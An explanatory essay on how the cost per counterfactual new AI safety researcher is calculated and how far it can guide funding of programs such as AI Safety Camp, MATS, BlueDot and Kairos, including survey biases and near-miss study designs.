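# Cost per counterfactual new AI safety researcher: what the figure measures and how far it can guide funding

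## What does the figure measure, and how do funders use it?

Cost per counterfactual researcher measures how much a program spends for each new person it brings into AI safety, the field concerned with keeping advanced AI systems from causing serious harm. A researcher is counterfactual if they would not have worked in the field without the program. Such programs do field-building, which means adding people, skills or institutions to a field instead of doing its research directly. Philanthropists fund most of these programs and want a way to compare them. The best-known estimate, from January 2024, put the cost at $12,000 to $30,000 for AI Safety Camp, whose organizers have used the estimate in their fundraising.

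The formula is short:

cost per counterfactual researcher = C / (N × p)

C is what the program spent, N is the number of participants, and p is the conversion rate, the share of participants who became counterfactual researchers. N × p is the number of researchers the program added to the field.

People easily confuse this figure with two simpler ratios. Suppose a hypothetical fellowship spends $600,000 on 60 people, and 18 months later 24 of them have jobs or funded positions in AI safety. These 24 count as placements whether or not the program caused them. If 18 of them would have reached the field anyway, the fellowship added six researchers, and p is 6/60, or 10 percent.

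| Measure | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Cost per participant | $600,000 / 60 | $10,000 |
| Cost per placement | $600,000 / 24 | $25,000 |
| Cost per counterfactual researcher | $600,000 / 6 | $100,000 |

An organizer could honestly quote any of these figures. But a donor who compared this fellowship's $100,000 with a rival's $25,000 per placement would think the rival costs a quarter as much, even though the two programs might be identical.

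An organizer can read C from the accounts and N from the attendance list, but p has to be estimated because it depends on what those 24 people would have done without the fellowship. If 21 of them would have entered the field anyway, p drops to 5 percent and the cost doubles to $200,000. If only 12 would have, the cost falls to $50,000. The figure also depends on choices such as whether to include the value of mentors' unpaid hours in C, and whether a policy analyst or an operations manager counts as a "researcher".

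The formula also gives an average cost, while a donor considering a top-up needs the cost of each additional researcher, which is the extra spending divided by the extra researchers it produces. Suppose the fellowship could add ten places for $80,000, but only 5 percent of the additional people would convert. The expected gain would be half a researcher, which works out to $160,000 per additional researcher, although the program's average cost would barely change.

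### Programs and funders

AI Safety Camp is a three-month online program in which teams work on AI safety projects. Its 11th edition ran from January to April 2026. Project leads, who need some research experience, propose the projects and choose their teams, according to the camp's call for applications. The camp's home page listed 27 public projects for the 11th edition, and the organizers expected ten hours a week from each collaborator. In *12th Edition of AI Safety Camp*, Remmelt Ellen writes that the camp is for early-career people who want to test their fit for the field, including lawyers, hardware designers, and people far from its hubs in London and the San Francisco Bay Area.

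MATS (ML Alignment & Theory Scholars) is a more intensive fellowship. Scholars spend 12 weeks doing research under a mentor, attend talks and workshops, and join the community of safety researchers in Berkeley, California. The eighth cohort had 98 scholars and 57 mentors, according to Longterm Wiki's *MATS ML Alignment Theory Scholars program*. MATS looks for the strongest applicants, many of whom already have some research experience.

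SPAR matches less experienced people with mentors for about three months of part-time remote research. Kairos, the nonprofit that runs it, received 6,000 applications for a single round in 2026, up from 2,400 six months before, and expected to accept well over 500 mentees. BlueDot Impact works with people at an even earlier stage, many of them new to the subject. It teaches online courses on technical AI safety and AI governance that last from about a week to a couple of months.

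Coefficient Giving, called Open Philanthropy until 2025, has funded MATS, BlueDot and Kairos. It granted MATS $3.4 million in June 2024, according to Open Philanthropy's *MATS Research — MATS Program 6.0 + 7.0*, and $23.6 million over two years in May 2025, according to the copy of the grant record in Longterm Wiki's *MATS Research — General Support*. The money comes from its team for field-building, which it calls capacity-building. That team had 11 staff and gave away more than $150 million in 2025, according to *The Case for AI Safety Capacity-Building Work* (2026) by Asya Bergal, a member of the team.

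The Long-Term Future Fund pools donations and makes much smaller grants, many of them to individuals. Bergal gives the example of Marius Hobbhahn, who received a grant from the fund in 2022 to do safety research on the side during his PhD. He later founded Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deceptive behavior.

Manifund is a crowdfunding site where donors get their pledges back unless the project reaches its minimum and Manifund approves it. AI Safety Camp used it to raise money for its 12th edition, with a minimum of $20,000 and a goal of $90,000. The Survival and Flourishing Fund, a philanthropic fund, offered to match each dollar. Ellen told donors that a budget of up to $126,000 would cover the basics, mainly the organizers' salaries and up to $1,000 per project for tools and computing. A low cost per researcher is a natural selling point when the sums are this small.

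### How far funders rely on it

Coefficient Giving's clearest public use of such a figure is in its Effective Giving & Careers fund, which does not specialize in AI. The fund helps people give more effectively and move into careers with more social value, in any cause. It started in 2022 and had made over 60 grants, worth more than $30 million, by the time of Coefficient Giving's *Going Bigger* (2026). In spring 2026 it held its first open call for careers organizations. Coefficient Giving's *RFP on Effective Careers* lists forecasts of impact and cost-effectiveness first among the selection criteria, followed by the strength of an applicant's plans, its track record, its room to grow and its fit with the existing portfolio.

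Coefficient Giving's *Reflecting on our Recent Effective Careers RFP* (August 2026) reports that the fund received 474 applications and awarded about $13.1 million to 28 organizations. The fund had put the chance of getting more than 40 applications at 25 percent. The most common grants went to career advising and fellowship programs in Sweden, France, Israel, Norway, Estonia and Poland with ties to effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good with limited resources. The fund judged these programs by how many high-impact career transitions they could bring about per unit of budget, and compared the result with its bar for funding.

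Transitions per unit of budget is the same ratio inverted, (N × p) / C, provided the fund counts only the transitions a program caused. The invented fellowship would score ten per million dollars. But "high-impact career transition" covers far more than new AI safety researchers. The same round funded a program that places graduate students in vaccine organizations and a master's degree in health economics for African professionals. Thirteen of the 28 grants have no particular cause focus, and global health is the most common focus among the rest.

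To compare such different careers, the fund has to put a value on each. Coefficient Giving estimated that each dollar spent on these grants would create about $5,500 of social benefit, but called its estimates early and uncertain. The figure is a funding-weighted average over roughly 85 percent of the recommended grants. It cannot be calculated from the cost per transition alone. If a transition cost $20,000, for example, it would have to be worth $110 million in the fund's units to give that return. The estimate therefore depends almost entirely on the value assigned to a career, and Coefficient Giving had listed how much to value different types of career shifts among its open questions that March. Open Philanthropy's *How we use back-of-the-envelope calculations in our grantmaking* (2025) describes how the organization routinely makes such rough calculations in its global health work.

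AI safety programs mostly apply to Open Philanthropy's capacity-building team. In its standing call for AI proposals, Open Philanthropy invited training programs, events, groups, media and other projects that might help people start working on AI risk or support those already doing so. The call set no threshold for cost per researcher.

Bergal's essay is the fullest public account of why that team believes in this work. It starts from a multiplier argument: a person who spends a little time getting one equally talented friend into safety work for life has nearly doubled the effect of their own career. This holds only if the friend can be persuaded and the time would not have been better spent on direct research. Most of Bergal's evidence is about whether people can be persuaded.

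In 2020 and 2023 the team surveyed people who worked, or seemed likely to work, on global catastrophic risks about what had shaped their careers. The 2023 table covers 329 respondents, who listed their four most important influences without prompting. Sixty percent named at least one program or organization that the team was funding. A quarter named a university group and a fifth named 80,000 Hours, a career-advice organization. Six people named MATS, then called SERI MATS, and five named BlueDot's online AI safety course. However, the answers mostly reflect the years 2020 to 2022, when MATS was very young. Bergal warns that the team found respondents ad hoc, some of them through capacity-building organizations, and that because the survey came from Coefficient Giving, people may have been more likely to name things it funds.

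Even a perfect version of this survey would not give us p, the conversion rate. The team asked people in or near the field what had influenced them, but calculating a conversion rate requires starting with everyone who took part in a program and counting those it brought into the field. University groups could appear in a quarter of the answers and still have a tiny conversion rate if they had reached tens of thousands of students who went on to do something else. The survey results are decent evidence that deliberate efforts can change careers, but they include no costs, so they can't show how much changing a career costs.

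Bergal goes further and argues that many recent hires at the larger safety organizations could found or help build capacity-building organizations, and would do more good that way. Bergal concedes that there is no rigorous method for comparing the two kinds of work and relies on intuition, backed by colleagues who share it. In the same essay, Buck Shlegeris, who runs the research organization Redwood Research, does not know how many of those hires could do this, but thinks MATS is at least competitive with Redwood as a way to get more safety research done.

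Julian Hazell, who makes AI governance grants at Coefficient Giving, was surprised over two years of grantmaking by how good the returns on talent programs looked. Hazell argues that three months of a fellow's pay costs little compared with the value of a redirected career, and that some alumni go on to train others. Hazell's own career shows a further benefit. A career development grant and a fellowship at GovAI, an AI governance research center, made Hazell a useful contributor much faster, but Bergal quotes Hazell as thinking the move into AI governance would probably have happened regardless. This is acceleration, which means bringing someone into productive safety work sooner than they would have got there anyway, and C / (N × p) does not count it. In the invented fellowship, 18 people would have entered the field anyway. If the program had brought half of them in a year earlier, it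 would have added nine years of work that its $100,000 figure leaves out.

### The Kairos grant

Kairos started in mid-2024. Besides SPAR, it supports university groups, and in 2026 it took over a series of career workshops and helped start a residency for generalists, people who run organizations and projects instead of doing research. In the second half of 2026, Kairos announced $50 million from Coefficient Giving to fund two years of work. It also reported that around 80 people had gone into full-time roles at core AI safety organizations after taking part in its programs, based on what it called a shallow retrospective. An AI agent searched for past participants who now held full-time safety jobs. Staff then checked each case by hand and counted only jobs at organizations they considered committed to the mission. Kairos considers the count conservative.

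The figure of 80 counts placements. Kairos did not give a number for how many were counterfactual, but it believes a large fraction were mainly due to its work. It bases this on how early its programs reach people, on surveys it runs before and after the programs, and on the fact that many of the 80 people had not dealt with any other AI safety program.

Dividing $50 million by 80 gives a meaningless figure of $625,000 per placement, because the $50 million pays for future work, while the 80 people came through programs that Kairos had already paid for. The money will also support a larger staff, since Kairos had three people as late as January 2026 but had since grown to 12 and was aiming for 18 by the end of the year. Part of the money will go to things that don't train researchers directly, including an incubator for new organizations and a shared database of program participants and job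 applicants.

A proper figure for the past would divide what Kairos had spent by the time of the retrospective by the counterfactual share of the 80. The announcement doesn't give that spending. The resulting figure might still be too high, because SPAR has grown fivefold under Kairos, so many participants are recent and have had little time to find a job. Kairos now estimates that its most promising people take five to nine months to start having an impact, down from its earlier assumption of one to three years.

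Funders can also use the figure to work out how many researchers a grant would have to add to the field. At $100,000 per counterfactual researcher, the $50 million grant would have to add 500. At $30,000, the top of the AI Safety Camp range, it would have to add nearly 1,700. Both targets treat the whole grant as recruitment spending, which is unfair to the incubator and the database, but Kairos and its funder can check the results against them in 2028.

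It is unclear how much the retrospective influenced the decision. Laura Thomas-Walters, an evaluation specialist, wrote in *Do AI Safety Talent Programmes Work?* (2026) that Kairos had raised the money on the basis of the retrospective. Kairos itself does not link the two, and months earlier Bergal had already said there was massive evidence for the kinds of mentorship programs, university groups and workshops that Kairos runs.

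Coefficient Giving may also have better numbers than it publishes. Thomas-Walters audited 17 talent programs and found that only one publishes a full cost per outcome and none has a comparison group. MATS's director, Ryan Kidd, replied that Coefficient Giving had done several highly detailed investigations of MATS's impact and never shared them publicly. Kidd expects that it did the same for its other large grantees. Kidd has an obvious interest in the matter, and did not describe what the investigations measured, so outsiders cannot tell whether a cost per counterfactual researcher played any part in the $23.6 million grant to MATS, or what that cost was.

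## Is AI Safety Camp cheaper than MATS at producing researchers?

AI Safety Camp costs far less than MATS per participant. It probably also costs less per counterfactual researcher, but that comparison depends on a conversion rate for the camp that is based on eight people and a conversion rate for MATS that nobody has published.

### How Arb reached $12,000 to $30,000

Holton and Yagudin produced the estimate at Arb Research, a consultancy that the camp's organizers hired to assess the camp. They looked up the publications of 101 people from the fourth, fifth and sixth camps, which had all run online and were long enough ago for later work to have appeared. Twenty-one had no publications on AI or AI safety before the camp and at least one afterwards, not counting the camp project or anything that grew out of it.

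Some of the 21 already had research experience in AI or a related field, so they may not have needed the camp. Excluding them leaves eight people, or 7.9 percent, who had plausibly changed careers. Holton and Yagudin considered Fabien Roger, who went on to Redwood Research, typical of the eight.

Holton and Yagudin also surveyed alumni of every camp and got 24 replies. Four people said the camp had been pivotal in getting them to start alignment research, and another eight said it had nudged them in a direction they were already taking. Four out of 24 is 17 percent, but people with strong feelings about a program are the most likely to answer a survey about it. They therefore calculated a lower bound by assuming that the camp had converted none of the people who didn't reply, which gives four out of 249 alumni, or 1.6 percent. They settled on a rate of 5 to 10 percent, with 70 percent confidence.

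They based the costs on the organizers' proposed budget of $60,000 to $300,000 a year and assumed 100 participants. The table applies each conversion rate to both ends of that budget range.

| Basis for the conversion rate | Rate | Cost per researcher, $60,000 budget | Cost per researcher, $300,000 budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| All new authors (21 of 101) | 20.8% | $2,900 | $14,400 |
| Top of Arb's range | 10% | $6,000 | $30,000 |
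| Plausible career changes (8 of 101) | 7.9% | $7,600 | $37,900 |
| Bottom of Arb's range | 5% | $12,000 | $60,000 |
| Survey floor (4 of 249) | 1.6% | $37,000 | $187,000 |

Pairing each budget with the low and high ends of Arb's range of conversion rates gives four costs per new researcher, from $6,000 to $60,000. The headline range uses only the middle two, which pair the small budget with the low rate and the large budget with the high rate. That would be reasonable if a better-funded camp converted twice as many people, but Holton and Yagudin have no evidence that it does. Later, when they compare the camp with paying an existing researcher about $80,000 for a year, they put the cost of a new researcher at about $40,000. That is above the headline range and close to the result for the large budget at a 7.9 percent conversion rate.

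The survey floor is probably too low. If the eight career changes are real, the camps converted at least eight of their 249 alumni, or 3.2 percent, and the cost would be $19,000 to $93,000. But with only eight cases, sampling error alone would allow a true rate anywhere from about 4 to 15 percent, and it is also uncertain whether those eight people needed the camp.

The costs and the rates also come from different camps, because the eight people attended past camps and the budgets were plans for future ones. AI Safety Camp's funding case from December 2023 describes both plans. The cheap version would cost $58,000 and pay two organizers for four months to get projects started, with no continuing support for the teams. The normal version would cost $313,000, including $185,000 in stipends for 40 project leads and 120 team members. Nobody knows whether the cheap version would produce researchers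 at the rate Arb found in the earlier camps.

Holton and Yagudin had no comparable figure for MATS, so they compared the camp with the Long-Term Future Fund's grants to people building up their research skills, which averaged $53,000 for a year. Even if every such grant produced a new researcher, the camp would be cheaper across the headline range, but not in Arb's most pessimistic case of $60,000.

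The camp's organizers paid $10,000 for Arb Research's assessment, as Ellen disclosed in the comments on the report. Both of Arb's directors had attended the camp. Sam Holton, who had no such connection, led the work and had expected nearly all participants to be heading into AI safety anyway.

### The organizers' case

In *This might be the last AI Safety Camp* (2024), Remmelt Ellen and Linda Linsefors used the $12,000 to $30,000 figure the same month to appeal for money. The ninth camp had just begun, with 130 participants on 26 projects, and the organizers were running it without pay. Some earlier grant money had come from the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, and after FTX collapsed, the camp froze $255,000 in case creditors tried to recover it. The organizers needed $28,000 to run a minimal tenth camp and had offers of $7,000.

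Besides low cost, they argued that the camp could grow without taking mentors away from MATS. MATS relies on well-known mentors, whose time is scarce, whereas the camp sets a much lower bar for its project leads. Linsefors wrote that these leads don't have to be good general mentors. They have to write a project plan, which the organizers help them improve, and then work on the project alongside their team. Many were happy to do this in return for help with their project.

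Linsefors also argued that the camp reaches people who are rejected by MATS or never apply to it. Anyone who thinks only MATS-style programs are worth running must believe that only the top talent matters, which Linsefors suspected was wrong, and that MATS never rejects anyone worth accepting, which Linsefors called "kind of insane". Some camp participants later got into MATS, which suggests that the camp can find people before a more selective program accepts them. Others have jobs or studies that leave them time only for a part-time program.

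Thomas Kwa, a safety researcher, was skeptical. Kwa thought there was a more than 30 percent chance that funders had turned the camp down for a good reason, and expected the best applicants to go to MATS or straight to the AI companies. Kwa also objected that the organizers had commissioned the assessment and that it counted researchers instead of estimating the value of their research. Ellen agreed that Arb's ties to the camp were a reason for caution. Linsefors accepted that the camp's participants were less talented on average, but said this was by design.

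### Where "50 times cheaper" comes from

The claim that the camp is "~50x cheaper" than MATS comes from Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, who took part in the 2021–22 camp and attended MATS. Commenting on the appeal, he wrote that MATS had done more for him and had more impact overall, but that the camp was so much cheaper that it was clearly worth continuing. He added that this was his personal opinion and that he had done no additional research.

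Another commenter, William Kiely, noticed that the factor of fifty looked odd next to Arb's estimate of $12,000 to $30,000 per new researcher for the camp, because it would mean that MATS spent $600,000 to $1.5 million on each one. Linsefors replied that Hobbhahn presumably meant cost per participant. With 100 participants, the camp's two budgets work out to $600 to $3,000 per person, and Linsefors guessed that MATS cost about $50,000 per person.

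MATS reported a cost of about $35,000 per scholar on its Manifund page, after a cohort of 60 scholars and 15 mentors. That is 12 to 58 times the camp's cost per participant. Hobbhahn's ratio of 50 is therefore a fair guess for the cheapest version of the camp, but about four times too high for the version with stipends. The ratio would apply to cost per counterfactual researcher only if the two programs had the same conversion rate.

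Stipends account for much of the gap. MATS pays its scholars to work full time, while the cheap version of the camp relies on unpaid participants. Ten hours a week for three months is about 130 hours, which would cost $3,900 per participant at $30 an hour, the low end of what Ryan Kidd said MATS scholars received. That is more than even the camp's larger budget provides per participant. A donor may not mind if participants bear that cost instead.

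### What MATS would have to achieve

A donor with $300,000 could fund a whole camp of 100 people or eight to nine MATS scholars. At Arb's rates, the camp would add five to ten researchers. MATS would have to turn 58 percent of those scholars into researchers to add five, and could not add ten even if it succeeded with all of them.

The MATS rates in the next table are illustrative. The last three columns show how many times as valuable the average MATS researcher would have to be for the two programs to be equally good value for a donor, depending on the camp's actual cost per researcher.

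| Assumed MATS conversion rate | MATS cost per counterfactual researcher | Break-even if the camp costs $12,000 | Break-even if the camp costs $30,000 | Break-even if the camp costs $187,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | $350,000 | 29 times | 12 times | 1.9 times |
| 20% | $175,000 | 15 times | 5.8 times | 0.9 times |
| 50% | $70,000 | 5.8 times | 2.3 times | 0.4 times |
| 80% | $44,000 | 3.6 times | 1.5 times | 0.2 times |

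The 80 percent row is close to the highest rate MATS could reach. Kidd reports that 80 percent of people who attended MATS before 2025 now work on AI safety, so the row assumes that none of them would have done so without MATS. Even at that rate, each additional researcher from MATS would cost more than the top of the camp's headline range.

MATS costs at least 12 times as much per participant as AI Safety Camp, so it is cheaper per researcher only if its conversion rate is higher by an even larger factor. If the camp converts 7.9 percent of its participants, MATS would have to convert more than 92 percent, which is hard to believe. If the camp converts only 1.6 percent on the small budget, MATS would still need more than 90 percent. If the camp converts 1.6 percent and pays stipends, 19 percent would be enough for MATS. The camp's advantage in cost per researcher is therefore fairly robust,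 unless it spends a lot and converts very few participants.

The $35,000 leaves out the time MATS staff spend on the program, and neither program's figure includes unpaid mentoring. Including both would probably widen the gap. On Arb's headline figures, if MATS turns half its scholars into researchers, each would have to be worth about two to six times as much as one from the camp to make up the difference. That is quite possible in a field where, as Kwa argued, a few people produce most of the impact.

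Peter Barnett, who attended the camp in 2021, guessed that it would be worth running even for someone who was 80 percent sure that only the top talent matters. Taken literally, that leaves a 20 percent chance that the camp's extra researchers are useful. The expected cost of a useful one then rises fivefold, to between $60,000 and $150,000. MATS would cost the same per useful researcher if its conversion rate were between 23 and 58 percent.

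### Whether the two programs are comparable at all

Kidd replied to Arb that MATS and the camp serve people at different stages. MATS aims mainly at acceleration, which the figure leaves out. Kidd wanted funders to judge each program by how well it does its own job, and to give more money to whichever stage is the bottleneck for the next. Holton agreed that the programs complement each other and that nobody can cleanly compare their costs per researcher.

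One AI Safety Camp alumnus described leaving a job, joining the camp, attending MATS twice, and then doing independent research for more than a year. If both programs claimed this person as a counterfactual researcher, a donor who added up their results would count one researcher twice. Crediting only one program would also be wrong if the person needed both to become a researcher.

Linsefors agreed that the programs do different things but rejected the idea of a pipeline with stages. People arrive at the camp with varied backgrounds, and someone who led a project one year may join another person's project the next. Gavin Leech, one of Arb's directors, thought BlueDot's introductory course was a better comparison than MATS, because the camp had once admitted about 80 percent of applicants while MATS admitted very few.

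BlueDot can't be included in that comparison yet because it has not published a cost per participant. According to *Do AI safety talent programmes work*, it has raised $35 million and advertises that 25 percent of its graduates get "impactful roles" within six months, but it doesn't define those roles or give the number of graduates. SPAR has no public cost per participant either, and Kairos's count of 80 placements covers all its programs combined.

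ML4Good, which runs eight-day bootcamps for people considering AI safety careers, has been more open about costs. Carolina Oliveira, then on its staff, told Gergő Gaspar that a bootcamp for 20 people cost about €30,000 on average, or €1,500 per participant. The cheapest cost €22,000, and one for 26 people cost about €40,000. Teachers and other staff were the largest expense, followed by the venue. ML4Good's founder had tried hackathons, talks and online courses, and concluded that bootcamps were the most cost-effective way to get people to commit to AI safety full time. Oliveira gave no conversion rate. If it were 5 to 10 percent, as Arb assumed for AI Safety Camp, ML4Good would spend €15,000 to €30,000 per counterfactual researcher.

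MATS has become more expensive. In 2024 it could add a scholar for $24,400, excluding the fixed costs of running a cohort. Kidd put the cost of each additional fellow at $40,800 when raising money for the 2026 programs. That figure may already be out of date, since MATS is offering fellows in its winter 2027 program $6,400 a month and a computing budget of up to $8,000 a month, or $16,000 for technical work. A fellow who used the whole budget for three months would cost at least $43,200, before housing, meals and travel.

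### Why the Long-Term Future Fund said no

Even if Arb measured past camps perfectly, later ones may not do as well. Oliver Habryka, who assessed the camp for the Long-Term Future Fund, was unexcited about almost all the project leads and teams for an upcoming camp, probably the one in 2023. The leads seemed to him markedly weaker than in earlier years, and they mattered more because the camp was now building its program around them. He considered funding only the few promising teams but recommended against a grant.

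Habryka still thought well of the fund's grants to earlier camps but objected to assuming that their results would carry over. Arb made that assumption when it applied a conversion rate from the fourth to sixth camps to future budgets. If weaker leads halved that rate, the cost per researcher would double. Jan Kulveit, another commenter, likewise thought the camps had differed too much in format, leadership and participants to be evaluated as one program.

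Lucius Bushnaq disagreed about the newer camps. Bushnaq had attended the sixth, might never have entered the field without it, and gave €5,000 to keep the camp going. After a brief look at the ninth camp's projects, Bushnaq thought they were no worse on average than those of the sixth, and was surprised, because established mentors had proposed the earlier projects. Neither Bushnaq nor Habryka had data on what newer participants went on to do. The organizers admitted they had not been very selective, having rejected a third of the proposals for projects to restrict AI development and a fifth of the other proposals.

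AI Safety Camp relied on small donations. According to the funding case for its 11th edition, it raised for the tenth $65,500 on Manifund, $7,500 from other private donors and $30,000 through the Survival and Flourishing Fund. The tenth camp drew 405 applications for 32 projects. For the 11th, the organizers asked for at least $40,000, which, with $21,000 left over from earlier camps, would pay two of them $30,500 each to run 25 projects.

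The Survival and Flourishing Fund offered to match up to $110,000 in donations for the 12th camp, according to AI Safety Camp's donation page, and $50,000 of that was unclaimed according to a later version of the appeal. If the basic budget of $126,000 again pays for about 100 participants, the camp will cost $1,260 per participant, about a thirty-second of what MATS spends on an additional fellow. At Arb's rates, that would be $12,600 to $25,200 per counterfactual researcher, almost the same as the headline range. But those rates come from the fourth to sixth camps. Holton had suggested repeating the analysis on the much larger eighth camp, which would have tested Habryka's doubts.

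## How can anyone tell what participants would have done otherwise?

The conversion rate is the weakest input to the cost figure, because nobody can observe what a participant would have done without the program. Programs also choose people who are likely to succeed. Suppose a fellowship admits 60 people, 48 of whom were going to work in AI safety anyway, and teaches them nothing. It can still truthfully report that 80 percent of its alumni work in the field. Selection bias makes this result look like the program's achievement when it reflects who was admitted.

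Jamie Bernardi, who ran BlueDot's introductory course, wrote in 2024 that people take such a course because the topic already interests them, so its organizers will never know which of the participants' later steps it caused. Holton and Yagudin list the same problem first among potential issues with the AI Safety Camp estimate.

### Asking the participants

The easiest way to estimate a conversion rate is to ask alumni. In Arb's survey, four of the 24 people who replied called AI Safety Camp pivotal. Elsewhere in the assessment, Holton and Yagudin mention five such people and present Gavin Leech, one of Arb's own directors, as typical. Leech may well be right about the camp's role, but in a sample this small, one person accounts for at least a fifth of the evidence.

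In 2024, MATS surveyed alumni of its first four programs, and 72 of about 157 (46 percent) replied. Of those who replied, 78 percent were working on AI alignment, either independently or in a job or internship. The share among all alumni could be anywhere from 36 percent, if none of the others were working on alignment, to 90 percent, if all of them were.

That figure is a placement rate. For the counterfactual, MATS reported that 78 percent of respondents (coincidentally the same number) said their publication "possibly" or "probably" would not have happened without the program. MATS did not report the two answers separately, and someone who answers "possibly" may think the chance is quite low. The question was also about a publication, most commonly a post on the forum LessWrong. An alumnus who would otherwise have spent the summer on a different safety project could truthfully answer "probably",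 even though the program had not added a new researcher to the field.

Thirty percent of the alumni said they would have attended MATS without a stipend, at a time when it paid $4,800 a month. Thomas-Walters considers this possibly the most important finding in the survey, because people that motivated would probably have found their own way into the field. But they might also have been willing to attend unpaid because MATS offered something they couldn't get elsewhere. A few alumni also reported harm, including one who said MATS had slowed their involvement in AI safety, and a count of converts doesn't subtract such people.

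BlueDot Impact's *2022 AI alignment course impact* goes further than either survey because it compares people's later careers with the plans they gave in their applications. BlueDot received 450 applications and offered 342 places. It judged that 18 of the 342 were already working on AI safety. Two years later, after looking people up online and surveying them, it counted 123 who were. Of the additional 105, 85 had said in their applications that they wanted to work in the field, and BlueDot claims only to have accelerated them. The other 20 had planned a different career or had no plan, and BlueDot believes that most of them would not be working on AI safety without the course.

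If all 20 count, the conversion rate is 5.8 percent. BlueDot also gave a cost for this older course: roughly £440 per student, or about £150,000 for 342 people. That is £1,200 for each person working in the field and £7,500 for each counterfactual researcher.

The split between 20 and 85 depends on what people wrote on a form. Some of the 85 might have given up on their plans without the course, which would make the rate too low. The rate could also be too high, because people who apply for a course on AI alignment are presumably already curious about it, and OpenAI's release of ChatGPT in November 2022, between the course and the follow-up, drew a lot of new attention to AI. BlueDot Impact also admits that in 2022 it did not know who was attending sessions or doing the reading, so some of the 20 may barely have taken the course. It could have looked up the 108 applicants it turned down to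 see how many had entered the field anyway.

### The 2026 audit

Looking up alumni, as Arb and Kairos did, avoids the problem of people who don't reply or who want to be kind to the organizers, but it doesn't show what the alumni would have done otherwise. Chris Clay assembled more than 600 alumni profiles from nine fellowships, and in January 2024 asked for help working out what proportion would have entered AI safety anyway, a number Clay called "The Golden Egg". As far as Thomas-Walters could tell two years later, nobody had worked out that proportion.

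Her audit covered 17 programs, including MATS, SPAR, BlueDot and AI Safety Camp. She used AI to find their published results and then checked each figure against the original page.

| Published by the program | Programs out of 17 |
|---|---|
| A comparison group of any kind | 0 |
| Outcome measures chosen before a cohort began | 0 |
| The response rate of the survey behind its claims | 2 |
| Caveats next to its headline figure | 2 |
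| A full cost per outcome | 1 |

Some of the most impressive figures had the least supporting evidence. LASR Labs, a research program, stated that 90 percent of its alumni had gone on to work in AI safety or security, but only in recruitment posts. The Talos Fellowship's figure of 70 percent, or 58 of 83 alumni, appeared only in an appeal for donations.

Thomas-Walters also observed that the best-funded programs tended to share the fewest details. Kidd thought this was itself a selection effect: AI Safety Camp paid for an outside assessment because it was struggling to raise money, and richer programs had no such incentive. That is probably true, but it also means that major funders had not made publication a condition of funding.

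ML4Good responded to the audit by publishing an impact assessment that it had previously used only in a funding application. The assessment included a response rate, a full cost per outcome and caveats. ML4Good also said it would aim to add a comparison group for its next cohort.

### Comparing near-misses

Thomas-Walters wants programs to compare the people who just got in with those who just missed out. Most of the data already exists, because programs keep applicants' scores. A study would go like this:

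1. Choose the outcome before looking at any results. She suggests full-time work on AI safety 18 months after the admission decision, with publications as a second measure.
2. Take the scores from a past round and find the cutoff.
3. Look up the people just above and just below it on LinkedIn and in conference proceedings. Ideally, whoever classifies their careers doesn't know who got in, although many profiles will give it away.
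4. Subtract the success rate below the cutoff from the rate above it.

The result is an estimate of the conversion rate for people near the cutoff. A fuller version, called a regression discontinuity design, fits a line to outcomes against scores on each side of the cutoff and measures the jump between the lines at that point. This accounts for the fact that people with higher scores tend to do better anyway. Programs would need either new consent from past applicants or a documented legal justification for using their data this way.

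The method works only if people on either side of the cutoff are nearly alike. Thomas-Walters cites a senior researcher who rated 60 junior AI safety researchers and later rated them again. The average rating barely moved, but the changes in individual ratings had a standard deviation of 1.37 points on a ten-point scale, and one of the two who turned out strongest was first rated "below average". If experts are that uncertain, a gap of a few tenths of a point between two applicants is very weak evidence that one is stronger.

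She points to *The Matthew effect in science funding* (Bol, de Vaan and van de Rijt, 2018) as a model. It studied a Dutch grant of €250,000 for recent PhDs, which went strictly to the applicants with the highest scores, and compared the two lowest-ranked winners in each competition with the two highest-ranked losers. Later, 26 percent of the narrow winners won a midcareer grant, compared with 10 percent of the narrow losers. After eight years the winners had received about €180,000 more in further funding, not counting the original grant, and were more likely to have become full professors (28 percent compared with 19 percent). Applicants in other neighboring ranks did not differ significantly in their chances of a midcareer grant, which suggests that the grant, rather than ability, caused the gap at the cutoff.

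But Bol and colleagues found no jump at the cutoff in publications or citations, so the grant changed people's careers without measurably improving their research. *Impact of early career medical research funding on subsequent publication outcomes* describes a similar pattern in the United Kingdom, where winners later raised more money but did not otherwise produce more, although women who won gained in citations and influence. An AI safety fellowship could likewise get people jobs without making them better researchers, and a study that measured only jobs would not show whether their research improved.

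In a much larger replication, Traag, Brady and colleagues (2025) analyzed almost 110,000 applications to 14 funding programs in Europe and North America. Among all applicants, 26 percent of those who won early funding also won later funding, compared with 15 percent of those who didn't win early funding. Among applicants close to the funding cutoff, the rates were 20 and 18 percent. Most of the 11-point gap was therefore due to selection, and the remaining difference might have been chance. A program that compared its alumni with everyone it had rejected would also count selection as part of its effect.

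Being rejected by a program also differs from the program not existing. In the Dutch study, 59 percent of narrow winners applied for a midcareer grant but only 40 percent of narrow losers did, and this was not because the losers had left academia. If people rejected by MATS lose heart and go back to software engineering, a near-miss study could overstate the program's effect, because they might have kept going had they never applied. If they enter the field through AI Safety Camp instead, the gap between accepted and rejected applicants will shrink. The smaller gap is the right one for a donor to MATS to use, since the camp would exist anyway.

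### Whether it would work for AI safety programs

Small cohorts are the most serious problem. The invented fellowship has 60 participants, 40 percent of whom end up in AI safety, and a true conversion rate of 10 percent. A near-miss study might find 12 successes among the 30 lowest-ranked fellows and nine among the 30 highest-ranked rejects. The difference of 10 points matches the true rate, but its 95 percent margin of error is about 24 points either way. Detecting a 10-point difference reliably would require roughly 350 people on each side of the cutoff.

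LASR Labs takes 12 to 16 people at a time, and ARENA, another training program, takes 30. Thomas-Walters therefore proposes pooling several programs. That would show whether such programs work in general, but it couldn't isolate the effect of any one of them, so it wouldn't help a donor choose between AI Safety Camp and MATS. SPAR has well over 500 mentees in a round, so it could probably get a useful answer about its own program by pooling a few rounds. One commenter worried that people would take an inconclusive result from a small study as proof that a program had failed.

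The estimate is also valid only near the cutoff. Thomas-Walters accepts this, but points out that a funder needs this estimate to decide whether a program should take 70 people instead of 60. It is less useful for deciding whether the program should exist.

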